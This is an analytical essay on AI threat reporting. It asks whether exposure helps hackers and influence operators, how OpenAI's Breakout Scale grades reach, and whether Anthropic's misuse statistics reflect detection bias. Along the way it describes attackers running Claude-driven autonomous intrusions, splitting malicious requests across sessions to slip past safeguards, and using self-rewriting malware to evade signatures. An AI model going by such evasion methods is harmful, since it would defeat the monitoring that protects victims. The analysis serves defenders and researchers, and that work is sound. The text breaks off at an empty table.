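Better models and public tools would probably have spread autonomous hacking by September 2026 even if Anthropic had kept GTG-1002 secret. Anthropic's report on the case may have persuaded some hackers to try it a little sooner. Anthropic could check whether banned users pasted in or mentioned the report, and whether groups that did so adopted the method earlier than other groups. Copying would also be easier to recognise if several groups repeated an unusual detail or mistake from the case.

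### How long does a published indicator stay useful?

APT1 replaced only what it had to, and the North Korean recruiters replaced even less, because changing their equipment took work. AI agents can now do some of that work. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used agents to rebuild malware that had been detected. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. People intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

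A hospital might take two days to add a newly published malware signature to its defences. If the attackers take 30 days to replace the malware, the signature protects the hospital for 28 days. If they take five days, it protects the hospital for three. If AI agents replace the malware in six hours, the signature is out of date before the hospital adds it, even if the hospital needs only one day.

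Anthropic did not report how long GTG-20006's rebuilds took, and wrote only that "at least in theory" such attackers can now move faster than defenders. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had already described experimental malware designed to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code, in one version every hour. That malware could not yet break into a victim's network, whereas GTG-20006 was using its own system in real operations.

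Keeping an indicator secret may not make it useful for longer, because agents like GTG-20006's can react to a detection without reading any report. Once a defender adds a secret signature to a product that attackers can test against, the attackers may discover that it detects them almost as quickly as if it had been published, which complicates any rule about releasing indicators.

An old indicator can still reveal a past break-in. Attackers who rebuild their malware today can't change the record of last month's version in a hospital's logs unless they have access to those logs. This is why the missing indicators mattered in the GTG-1002 case even if the hackers had already moved on. But this only works if the hospital kept its logs. Kutscher reports that hackers using one backdoor stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days.

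Some signs of an attack are harder to change than a malware file. GTG-20006 could disguise its malware, but it still had to copy large numbers of emails out of its victims' mailboxes. Kutscher recommends looking for such unusual behaviour instead of relying only on fixed indicators. This should still work after attackers rebuild their malware, though it may also flag an employee backing up their mail.

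Automation could also make defenders' documents easier for attackers to search. Anthropic described a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money to keep it private. The affiliate appeared to collect submissions to bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and use them to research particular targets. It also claimed that two companies it had broken into and extorted had paid it bounties of $2,000 and $5,000. A bug report can name a company and a weakness, so it probably helps an attacker far more than a general warning about AI does.

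The North Korean group had several people looking up entries from a public list. An AI agent could check every new entry and replace whatever the entry exposed, without tiring or competing with colleagues. If defenders counted attacks by matching published indicators, the group would then seem to disappear soon after each report, even if it was attacking as many people as before.

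## Does exposing influence operations weaken or reward them?

Mandiant's report set APT1 back months and gave it no benefit, because publicity doesn't help hackers steal documents. But people who run influence operations want attention, and a report about their operation gives them some. If a client is paying them, they can also show the client the coverage as proof that they are having an effect.

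The best evidence that this happens comes from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that began in 2022 and aimed to weaken Western support for Ukraine. Its operators built copies of well-known news websites, filled them with pro-Russian articles and spread the links through thousands of fake social media accounts. The Social Design Agency, a firm with close ties to the Russian state, was one of its main contractors. In early September 2024, the US Justice Department published extensive evidence about the campaign. A few weeks later, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that it had received files hacked from inside the operation (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

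### What the firm told its funders

Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, described the files in a Foreign Affairs article, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024). The firm had logged 163 news stories about its impact, translated investigations of itself, and told its funders that its exposure was a success.

The fake sites had few readers. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service counted just over 800,000 views across 700 of them between November 2023 and August 2024. That is about 1,100 views per site, or roughly four a day, and some of those probably came from researchers and automated programs. If each of the 163 news stories had 5,000 readers, the coverage was read about as often as the fake sites were viewed in those months. But the news readers were learning that the sites were fake, and a count of stories doesn't distinguish that from being fooled by one.

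For *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a report for Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) studied more than 3,000 leaked documents from the firm. They concluded that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, that countermeasures had not worked as intended, and that the firm had exploited them to strengthen its position. The agency published this criticism of its own field, but said in the preface that it did not necessarily share all of the recommendations.

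Rid's findings and the Swedish report both rest on leaked files, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The files are also better evidence of what the firm claimed than of what it achieved, since it had an incentive to exaggerate its success. But Colley (2026) drew on wider research in *Counter-FIMI*, a review for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, and similarly judged that Doppelganger had arguably received far more media and political attention than its impact warranted.

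### Did exposure keep the money coming?

Rid also claims that Western exposure helped keep the firm funded. The log and the translations support this to some extent, because the firm presumably knew its clients and probably wouldn't have collected press coverage for them if they didn't care about it.

But the files show only how the firm argued for its funding, not why the funders agreed. Al-Zawahiri's message to Atef had the same limitation. Russia was at war and had its own reasons to pay for propaganda in countries that were arming Ukraine. The firm also had other numbers to offer a client who wanted evidence of activity. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimated that the firm's adverts had drawn over 123,000 clicks in the European Union after July 2023, based on 480 leaked screenshots from Facebook's advertising software and more than 8,000 adverts that researchers had already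 found.

The firm kept working after it became notorious. The EU sanctioned it in July 2023, and by that December it was running a second campaign, Operation Undercut, according to Recorded Future (2024). This fits Rid's claim, but it fits equally well with the possibility that funders would have paid the firm without the notoriety.

Chinese operations suggest how a contractor might show results without press coverage. One network, which OpenAI called Sneer Review, used ChatGPT to write a performance review of its own work, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT polish regular status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. According to one update, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on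 over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts had more than 300 shares or comments. Even with so little engagement, the unit could report a large number of posts. Operators who need to show results can usually find something to count, so the Social Design Agency would probably have had a pitch without any news stories, though the stories may have improved it.

Exposure could benefit a firm that runs influence operations even if the coverage makes its client only slightly more likely to renew its contract. Suppose the firm expects $200,000 in profit from a renewal, and exposure forces it to spend $20,000 on new websites and accounts. The firm comes out ahead if the coverage raises the chance of renewal by more than ten percentage points. If it also loses a $100,000 advertising budget, for example because its suppliers refuse to deal with it, the coverage would have to raise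 the chance by more than 60 points, which is much less plausible.

A proper test of Rid's claim would compare the firm's contracts before and after bursts of coverage, or compare its funding with that of similar contractors who had not been exposed. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can measure influence on an audience only by comparing its behaviour with what it would probably have done otherwise. The same is true of influence on a funder. Rid has good evidence that the firm used its exposure to impress its clients, but it is only plausible that the firm would have received less money without the exposure.

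### Which kinds of exposure hurt?

Rid argues that exposing an operation's funders, staff and methods hurts it, whereas exposing its output does not, so he does not conclude that researchers should keep quiet. A screenshot of a fake newspaper article shows the client that the firm has been working, but a list of the firm's employees, or a document showing that it inflated its results, is harder to present as a success.

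Removing an influence operation's output can also hurt the operation, even if describing that output doesn't. The leaked files suggest that Meta's repeated removals of the firm's accounts pushed it away from Facebook and Instagram. CheckFirst found, however, that Meta earned at least $338,000 from the firm's adverts in the EU alone after the EU sanctioned the firm. Both could be true if the firm stopped trying to build lasting accounts but kept buying adverts through disposable ones. The adverts were also a fairly expensive way to find readers for a fake newspaper, at about $2.75 a click.

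Colley's review found that takedowns generally cause "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". Many of Doppelganger's copied sites were basic and unfinished, which suggests that their makers expected to lose them and put little effort into them. In one status report, the Chinese user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts from a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi within the first few days. The campaign continued, but its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had only 108 views. The removals may have helped to keep its audience that small, although many of the surviving posts had no engagement either.

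Exposing the people and money behind an operation has had its clearest success in the United States. In 2024, prosecutors alleged that the Russian broadcaster RT had secretly paid an American company, Tenet Media, $10 million to make videos. The company shut down, and YouTube closed its channel, which had 316,000 subscribers. But the exposure came with criminal charges, so it's hard to say how much the publicity would have done alone. Tenet Media also depended on Americans not knowing who was paying, whereas the Social Design Agency's clients already knew they were funding Russian propaganda and probably did not mind.

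The September 2024 leak tested Rid's distinction because it revealed the firm's internal workings in detail. The campaign seems to have survived. In May 2026, DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) still described Doppelganger as an active network of fake news sites, Telegram channels and automated X accounts. Colley cites a 2026 finding by EU DisinfoLab, a research group, that the firm still had access to web hosting in the Netherlands, advertising services in Ireland and other European suppliers, despite the sanctions. The leak may have made the firm's work slower or more expensive, so this doesn't refute Rid, but it suggests that exposing names has little effect when nobody enforces the penalties meant to follow.

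Sometimes exposure changes an operation's methods. In October 2024, OpenAI reported on Stop News, a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and Britain that had relied heavily on AI-generated pictures. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference online, later found that the use of such pictures had "fallen drastically" since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) found the same change when the operators returned. They now used ChatGPT mostly for text, and other companies' tools to make videos with an AI newsreader. OpenAI had also banned their accounts, so the bans alone could have caused this shift.

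### Exploiting the fear of manipulation

Some operators seek exposure from the start. In 2020, Facebook's security staff popularised the term "perception hacking" for attempts to convince people that manipulation is everywhere, whether or not it is. On the eve of the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had interfered in the 2016 election, claimed to be running thousands of fake accounts that could sway the result. Making such a claim requires hardly any real accounts. People who believe it may distrust the election or assume that strangers who disagree with them online are foreign agents.

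American military hackers took the agency offline around the time of the same elections. Colley writes that it is unclear how disruptive this was or whether it sent the message the United States intended. News of the attack probably made the agency's boast more believable.

Perception hacking can work like Merton's bank run. Operators falsely claim to have great power over public opinion, and the claim becomes partly true if enough people act on it. Officials and journalists who repeat the claim to warn people can help make it partly true.

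In Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that researchers exposed in 2024, the operators emailed journalists and fact-checkers and asked them to verify videos and images that the operators or their associates had faked. This could help the operators because each request used up a fact-checker's time and each published fact-check gave the fake a new audience. PGI, a consultancy, uses the Doppelganger campaign to argue more generally that influence operators try to burden those who detect them, just as defenders try to burden operators.

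Colley finds that fact-checking is the best-studied countermeasure and that, on balance, it reduces belief in false claims, so fact-checkers could argue that their work does some good even when a troll has requested it. But it can only help people who believe the claim or would otherwise have encountered it. If 200 people have seen a fake video and 50,000 read an article debunking it, nearly everyone who knows about the video learned of it from the fact-checker. Most of them will not believe it, but they may well conclude that Russian fakes are everywhere, in which case Operation Overload would have worked as perception hacking.

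Domestic political groups can also exploit fear of foreign manipulation. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that Chinese operators had posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising electricity prices, a view many Americans hold. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told CyberScoop that the operation had not created the debate and that "we didn't see any signs that it succeeded". But Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the report to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. People worried about their electricity bills could then be taken less seriously, even though hardly anyone had seen the Chinese posts.

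CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI had an interest here because it was raising money to build data centres. OpenAI also linked the second campaign in its report to a network of X accounts that had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. This made an honest account of the operation's reach especially important. It doesn't make the findings wrong, and Nimmo's statement worked against OpenAI's interest.

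### How OpenAI grades an operation's reach

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed before joining the company. *The Breakout Scale* describes six categories. Category One operations stay in one community on one platform. Category Two operations spread either to several platforms or to several communities, and Category Three operations do both. Mainstream media amplify Category Four operations, and celebrities or politicians amplify Category Five operations. Category Six operations trigger a policy response or other concrete action, or include a call for violence.

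Anyone can check a grade on the scale against public posts as soon as the posts appear, without knowing what the operators wanted or whether anybody changed their mind. But the scale measures how far a message has travelled, not how many people saw it, as some of OpenAI's recent grades show.

| Operation | What OpenAI observed | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (Chinese) | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
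| Stop News (Russian) | 172 followers on its main X account; 63,300 views for its top video | 2, previously 3 |
| International Burke Institute (Russian) | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Fish Food (Russian) | 1.4 million subscribers to the main Telegram channel it supplied | High 3 |
| No Bell (Russian) | A Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
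| Trolling Stone (several countries) | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |

Trolling Stone defended an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, yet it ranks above Fish Food, which wrote for Rybar, a Russian network with well over a million followers. Trolling Stone ranks higher because regional news sites published some of its articles, which counts as a breakout on the scale. This is reasonable, since a reader is more likely to trust a local newspaper than an anonymous account. But a client who saw only the two grades would conclude that the smaller operation had done better.

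View counts can mislead too. Fish Food's operators generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that account size probably mattered more than the use of AI. Quoting only the highest view count would have made AI propaganda look far more powerful than quoting all six.

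Operators can also trick the graders. OpenAI placed Stop News in Category Three in 2024, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material without the sites' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the grade to Category Two and explained why. For about a year, though, anyone selling the operators' services could have cited OpenAI's judgement that they had reached real communities.

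Taken literally, a "policy response" in Category Six would include sanctions against the operators, so a government could raise an operation's grade by reacting to it. Similarly, a newspaper article warning about an operation could count as mainstream media coverage. It makes more sense to count only coverage that passes on the operation's message and policies that the operators wanted. Otherwise, analysts using the scale would score Doppelganger's 163 news stories much as the Social Design Agency did.

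Some operations do harm without reaching a wide audience. OpenAI did not grade the Chinese law enforcement campaign, most of whose visible posts got almost no engagement. The user claimed that the operators had filed thousands of false complaints against Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government, and created dozens of accounts that imitated his. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's real account, and fake ones were appearing in its place in search results. The campaign could have silenced Hui even if the public read none of its posts.

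*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits operations that seek to go viral but misjudges those that don't need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 statement that operations built on forming relationships and joining communities needed new measures alongside the existing scale. A low grade is therefore good evidence that a campaign seeking mass attention failed, but only weak evidence that a harassment campaign failed.

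### Does a low grade limit the reward?

A grade could limit the reward by leading journalists to play the story down or funders to doubt their contractors. There is some evidence of the effect on journalists. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) added in its headline that the data centre operation had "achieved basically nothing". Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) said near the top that the campaigns did not appear to have been effective, and CyberScoop reported the grades.

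Other coverage was less careful. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) credited the accounts with an effect OpenAI had not found, though the article's opening said only that they had "sought to stir up" opposition. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, described the operators as working on behalf of Beijing. OpenAI, however, had traced one campaign to a private company that probably worked for provincial governments, and could not establish which institution was behind the other.

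These few examples can't show whether grades change coverage in general. Journalists might have played the operation down even without a grade, because OpenAI also said plainly that the posts had attracted little attention. Coverage also depends on how interesting the story is. When OpenAI published its February 2026 report, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) led with the plan to discredit Takaichi, who was by then Japan's prime minister. That was the only influence operation in the report without a grade, but it made a better story than either of the operations OpenAI had placed in Category Four.

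OpenAI sometimes gives an operation a lot of attention despite grading it low. It devoted a whole report to the two Chinese campaigns and promoted it with a livestream (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the campaigns showed which messages Chinese operators were testing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank with an index that praised Russia's sovereignty. In a sample of 36 articles on the institute's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI similarly justified covering the operation by arguing that its infrastructure, which the operators could build on later, mattered more than its small audience.

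The argument for early exposure is reasonable for a fake institute, since academics and journalists can then avoid citing it. It is weaker for X accounts that nobody followed, which the operators could replace in an afternoon. In both cases, the report shows the operators that an American company considered their work worth reporting.

Funders are harder to reach than journalists because a contractor can put the Bloomberg headline in its log, leave out the grade and translate only the passages that suit it. The grade would hurt the contractor if a rival or a sceptical official read the original report. Fish Food's main user had ChatGPT edit plans for influence campaigns in Africa, one with a budget of up to $600,000 a year, so contractors in this market have a reason to point out each other's failures. Rybar, though, might be able to use its grade, "the top end of Category 3", to attract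 clients.

OpenAI is unusually well placed to find out which of these happens, because operators keep asking ChatGPT to write their progress reports. OpenAI could check those reports to see whether the operators it bans passed the grade on to their managers or left it out.

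## What do AI companies' misuse figures measure?

A hacker who misuses an AI company's model appears in the company's published figures only if a classifier or an investigator detects the activity, a reviewer decides that it breaks the rules, the company bans the account, and somebody then decides to publish the result. To sort hackers by what they did, the company also needs detailed records.

Some misuse goes uncounted at every step, and some kinds more often than others. In September 2026, Anthropic described a hacker who made openly malicious requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of them, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the hacker split the work into smaller sessions. The company is therefore probably better at finding careless hackers than patient ones.

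Reviewers then have to interpret what the classifiers flag. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that a "meaningful share" of threat activity fell into a grey zone, where users ask for a translation, a code change or a new website. Such requests may be innocent or part of a fraud, and a company that banned everyone who made them would mostly ban honest customers.

The number of banned accounts also differs from the number of people behind them. After Anthropic banned a reseller's accounts in May 2026, the reseller returned within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities, so a count of banned accounts could include the same reseller several times. Another reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, and those customers would be counted as a single user.

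### The 832 accounts

In Anthropic's study of 832 banned hacking accounts, Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match to the ATT&CK catalogue, so they left out others that the company banned in the same year. Some of the 832 came from automated safeguards and others from investigations. The researchers extracted 13,873 observations of techniques, or about 17 per account, from summaries that Anthropic produced of each account's activity.

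The techniques counted most often may also be the easiest to detect. Hackers used Claude to develop attack capabilities in 69% of the accounts, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues concluded that most attackers use AI to prepare for an attack and relatively few use it once they are inside. They may be right, but classifiers could easily miss more of the lateral movement, because system administrators also log in to other servers all day, while a request for malware stands out. The study shows that at least 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement.

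Some behaviour can't appear in these counts because ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system that runs a whole attack, changes its plan as it goes or acts without a person's approval. The espionage group GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had Claude choose and connect the steps. Guru and colleagues consider this kind of automation the most important difference between attackers, but it accounts for none of their 13,873 observations.

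Anthropic and MITRE are discussing possible changes to the catalogue. If MITRE adds entries for autonomous behaviour, the first study to use them will record a jump from zero, even if hackers have been doing it for years.

To compare accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each one an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added these parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero in one would not make the whole score zero. For example, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent might accidentally create an exploit that spreads by itself. Multiplication would give this case a score of zero, but Anthropic would still want to know about it.

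This is a sensible way to decide which accounts deserve attention, but it makes the score a poor measure of damage. Guru and colleagues point out that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so risk scores can rise without any rise in successful attacks.

### How much of the rise could detection explain?

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second, and chance is very unlikely to explain the rise. Even if only 100 of the 832 accounts came from one period, random variation would hardly ever produce a gap of nearly 23 percentage points.

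Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed, and a short calculation shows how much better it would have to be to explain everything. Let *h* be the true share of higher-risk accounts among all the accounts that hackers use. Let *p* be the chance that a higher-risk account ends up in the study, and *q* the chance for a lower-risk account. Then

higher-risk accounts in the study ÷ lower-risk accounts in the study = [*h* ÷ (1 − *h*)] × (*p* ÷ *q*)

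The left-hand side rose from 33.5 ÷ 66.5, or 0.50, in the first period to 56.1 ÷ 43.9, or 1.28, in the second. If *h* stayed the same, *p* ÷ *q* must have grown by a factor of about 2.5. The whole rise would therefore follow if higher-risk accounts became about 2.5 times as likely to be caught and coded, relative to the rest.

Suppose 1,000 hackers use Claude in each period, and 200 of them are higher-risk. In the first period, the study includes 80 of the 800 lower-risk hackers and 40 of the 200 higher-risk ones, so a third of the hackers in the study are higher-risk. In the second, it includes 80 lower-risk hackers again but 102 higher-risk ones, so the share rises to 56%. The share would also be 56% if the study included 40 higher-risk hackers again but Anthropic had enough detail to include only 31 lower-risk ones.

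A smaller improvement in detection would explain part of the rise. The table assumes that the study was equally likely to include either kind of account in the first period, which would make the true starting share 33.5%.

| Growth in the relative chance of including a higher-risk account | True higher-risk share in the second period |
|---|---:|
| None | 56% |
| 1.5 times | 46% |
| 2 times | 39% |
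| 2.5 times | 34% |
| 3 times | 30% |

In the last row, hackers had become less dangerous on average while the published figure rose by more than 20 points.

Smaller increases at several steps can combine to produce a factor of 2.5. If, relative to other accounts, higher-risk accounts' chance of triggering a flag rose by a factor of 1.5, and their chances of being banned after review and of leaving enough detail each rose by a factor of 1.3, the combined factor would be about 2.5. Anthropic improved its classifiers after finding GTG-1002 in September 2025, so a better detection system caught at least some of the second period's accounts, though outsiders can't tell how much better it was.

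### Signs that hackers changed too

Some of the techniques in the accounts changed as one would expect if hackers were doing more dangerous things. Between the two periods, looking up the user accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. Hackers usually need to be inside a network to do either. Developing attack capabilities fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

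This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the risk score, but it still depends on which accounts Anthropic caught. A classifier that got better at spotting activity inside networks would produce the same pattern. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both periods, which makes it less likely that Anthropic just recorded the later accounts in more detail.

The changes in technique are also modest compared with the jump in risk. One possible reason is that the boundary between low and medium risk falls near the middle of the sample. If many accounts score close to that boundary, a small change in behaviour, or in how the same behaviour is scored, would move many of them across it.

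Evidence from outside Anthropic is more helpful, because Anthropic's classifiers can't have influenced it directly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen hackers use agentic AI in real attacks. By May, it was describing a suspected Chinese group that had deployed AI agents against two targets. Google's November report was titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google may also have been looking harder, and most of this evidence dates from the end of Anthropic's study period or later. But two companies with different sources saw the same trend among hackers.

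Hackers probably moved towards more dangerous uses of AI, but by less than the published percentages suggest, because detection almost certainly improved during the year. Anthropic had the strongest reason to improve it for the accounts it was most worried about.

### From the score to the classifiers and back

Guru and colleagues describe each step of a feedback loop, though they don't call it one. They calculated the risk score by "drawing on our safety classifiers" and other intelligence. Anthropic then began expanding its classifiers "to catch techniques that correlate with high ARiES scores". The expanded classifiers will help select the accounts in any later study and may also help score them.

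If the new classifiers doubled the number of accounts that Anthropic catches using Claude for lateral movement, and nothing else changed, a repeat of the study would find 108 such accounts out of 886, or 12.2%, up from 6.5%. Lateral movement would seem nearly twice as common. The average risk score would also rise, because accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored about 10 points higher than the others. A manager who used these numbers to assign the next investigators would be following something like the proportional rule in the monitoring model.

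Guru and colleagues tested for one kind of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. The ranking of accounts hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.96, and the top six accounts kept their order. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on judgements about skill, but the test doesn't measure how much the classifiers affect the score.

The finding that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker may also be circular. Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that weight counts toward an account's score, accounts with lateral movement were bound to score higher.

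The new classifiers are still reasonable, because a hacker moving through a hospital's network is a more urgent threat than one still writing malware, regardless of how the two are scored. But they will make it harder to compare the next set of figures with this one.

### A new category of misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 report added a category for conventional weapons, such as missiles, bombs and armed drones. It described three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A chart of published cases would show weapons misuse going from zero to six in less than a year.

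Four of the six cases involved people developing software or specifications for weapons, and Anthropic found all four through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. The count covers only incidents Anthropic discovered, so it depends on when the company began looking. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and other outside investigators used to uncover this kind of work, often by studying recovered hardware. An AI company can now see some of it while the engineers are still writing the code.

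The misuse itself was real. The group in Yemen used separate copies of Claude to write guidance software, do research and check the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. A freelance team in Russia began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. That project was new, but one new project can't show whether such projects are becoming more common.

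Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, so it should find more cases even if the number of weapons engineers using Claude stays the same. The increase may also be larger for some kinds of misuse than others. In one of the Russian cases, a procurement manager used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes. Anthropic says such cases are especially hard to identify because each request looks mundane. A classifier that detects missile guidance code won't necessarily detect an order for magnetometers. Weapons design could therefore start to look much more common than procurement only because it is easier to detect.

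The countries in the list also reflect how Anthropic finds users. It restricts access to Claude by region, and several of these users had disguised their location, which gave the company a second reason to investigate or ban them. An engineer doing similar work where Claude is available would have broken only one rule. Anthropic's warning that its cases "aren't typical misuse" applies to the users' countries as well as their actions.

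### Whom do commercial reports leave out?

Cybersecurity firms have published threat reports for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have checked what is missing from them. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) covers 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Security firms wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71. Only 82 of the firms' reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities, and 22 had such attacks as their main subject.

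To check whether hackers simply attack civil society less often than governments and companies, Maschmeyer and colleagues looked at reports on a single group, APT28, which US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab, a university research group that studies digital threats to civil society, had found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of APT28's phishing campaigns, just behind governments at 24%. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society targets, and only two focused on them.

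Maschmeyer and colleagues say this is because the reports are largely advertising. Security firms give them away to attract customers for private intelligence and protection, and few charities can afford either. The firms therefore prefer to report on unusual techniques, prominent victims and well-known attackers. They attributed 40 attacks on civil society to states, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. Independent centres attributed 17 such attacks to states, but only 6 to those three countries. The other states they named included Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

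The independent reports aren't a fair sample either, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, because the centres set out to study civil society. The comparison therefore can't establish the true mix of attackers, but it does show that someone who read only the commercial reports would have missed some attacking governments entirely.

AI companies should be less prone to one part of this bias. They see what an attacker types, so they can report an attack even if the victim isn't a paying customer. OpenAI's February 2026 report, for example, had a long section on a Chinese campaign against dissidents. The preference for novelty remains, since Anthropic says it chooses its most notable and novel cases. The advertising also remains, at least at Google. On the day its November 2026 threat report came out, Google also published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promoted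 a product called Google AI Threat Defense alongside the news that attackers were turning to autonomous methods. Google may be describing the threat accurately, but a company selling the defence has little reason to report that attacks haven't changed.

### PromptLock

Threat data can also include attacks that never happened. In late August 2025, the security firm ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock used one of OpenAI's free models to write new code on each computer it infected, and that code could search for, copy and encrypt files. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files to see whether antivirus products recognise them.

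Researchers at New York University created PromptLock and uploaded it during their final tests, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. ESET found it without knowing where it was from. ESET said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in a real attack and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. After the researchers got in touch, ESET added an update on 3 September but stood by its description of PromptLock as "the first known case of AI-powered ransomware". That description is defensible as a statement about the code, but the discovery provided almost no evidence about criminals.

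PromptLock still appears in public records of AI threats. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry titled *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry correctly explains that nobody had used the program maliciously, but a simple count of the monitor's entries would include it. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed PromptLock in a table of five kinds of malware with new AI features that it had detected that year. The table labelled PromptLock experimental and a proof of concept, but did not mention NYU.

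New York University's engineering school then wrote in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* that the findings in Google's report confirmed that attackers were now creating similar malware, though one of the five programs in the report's table was the university's own.

The school still had a point, because hackers had used three of the other four in real operations. APT28, for instance, had attacked Ukrainian targets with a program that used an AI model to generate commands for collecting documents. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* similarly argued that criminals were already using AI to encrypt files and extort victims. Anthropic had reported one such extortion case in August 2025, with at least 17 victims, so worry about AI-powered extortion was justified even though PromptLock itself was only a proof of concept.

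Md Raz, the lead author of the university's paper, was pleased with the confusion. He told CyberScoop that reports of PromptLock being "in the wild" had spread the news widely and started people talking about defences. The publicity may well have helped, but it also means that part of the 2025 discussion of AI ransomware was a response to a laboratory demonstration.

### How OpenAI and Google choose their cases

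OpenAI mostly counts networks, and its total had reached more than 40 by October 2025. That total can't be compared with Anthropic's 832 accounts, because a network can consist of a few accounts or many, and because OpenAI reported the networks as individual cases instead of sampling them. OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covered only two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, but that doesn't show that misuse had fallen.

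OpenAI sometimes includes an operation in its reports for reasons other than its size. The International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, had a small audience, but OpenAI wrote that it stood out for "its elaborate construction". Investigators learn something new from unusual cases like this, but reporting them makes the average influence operation look more sophisticated than it is. OpenAI has also written that its evidence on scams is too fragmentary to compare them reliably.

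Google's first report on the misuse of Gemini (Google, 2025) started with government-backed hackers and influence operators whom its analysts already tracked. The big advantage of this approach is that Google can sometimes follow the same group from a prompt to an attack, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often have to guess what happened after the user closed the chat. In one case that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in February 2026, a group used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and login details, and soon afterwards Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts.

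A list of known groups leaves out new ones. Google's later reports cover more criminals, draw on break-ins that Mandiant investigated and include AI tools made by other companies. The November 2026 report describes many more kinds of misuse than the January 2025 report, partly because Google was covering more.

| Source | How a case gets in | What it counts | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
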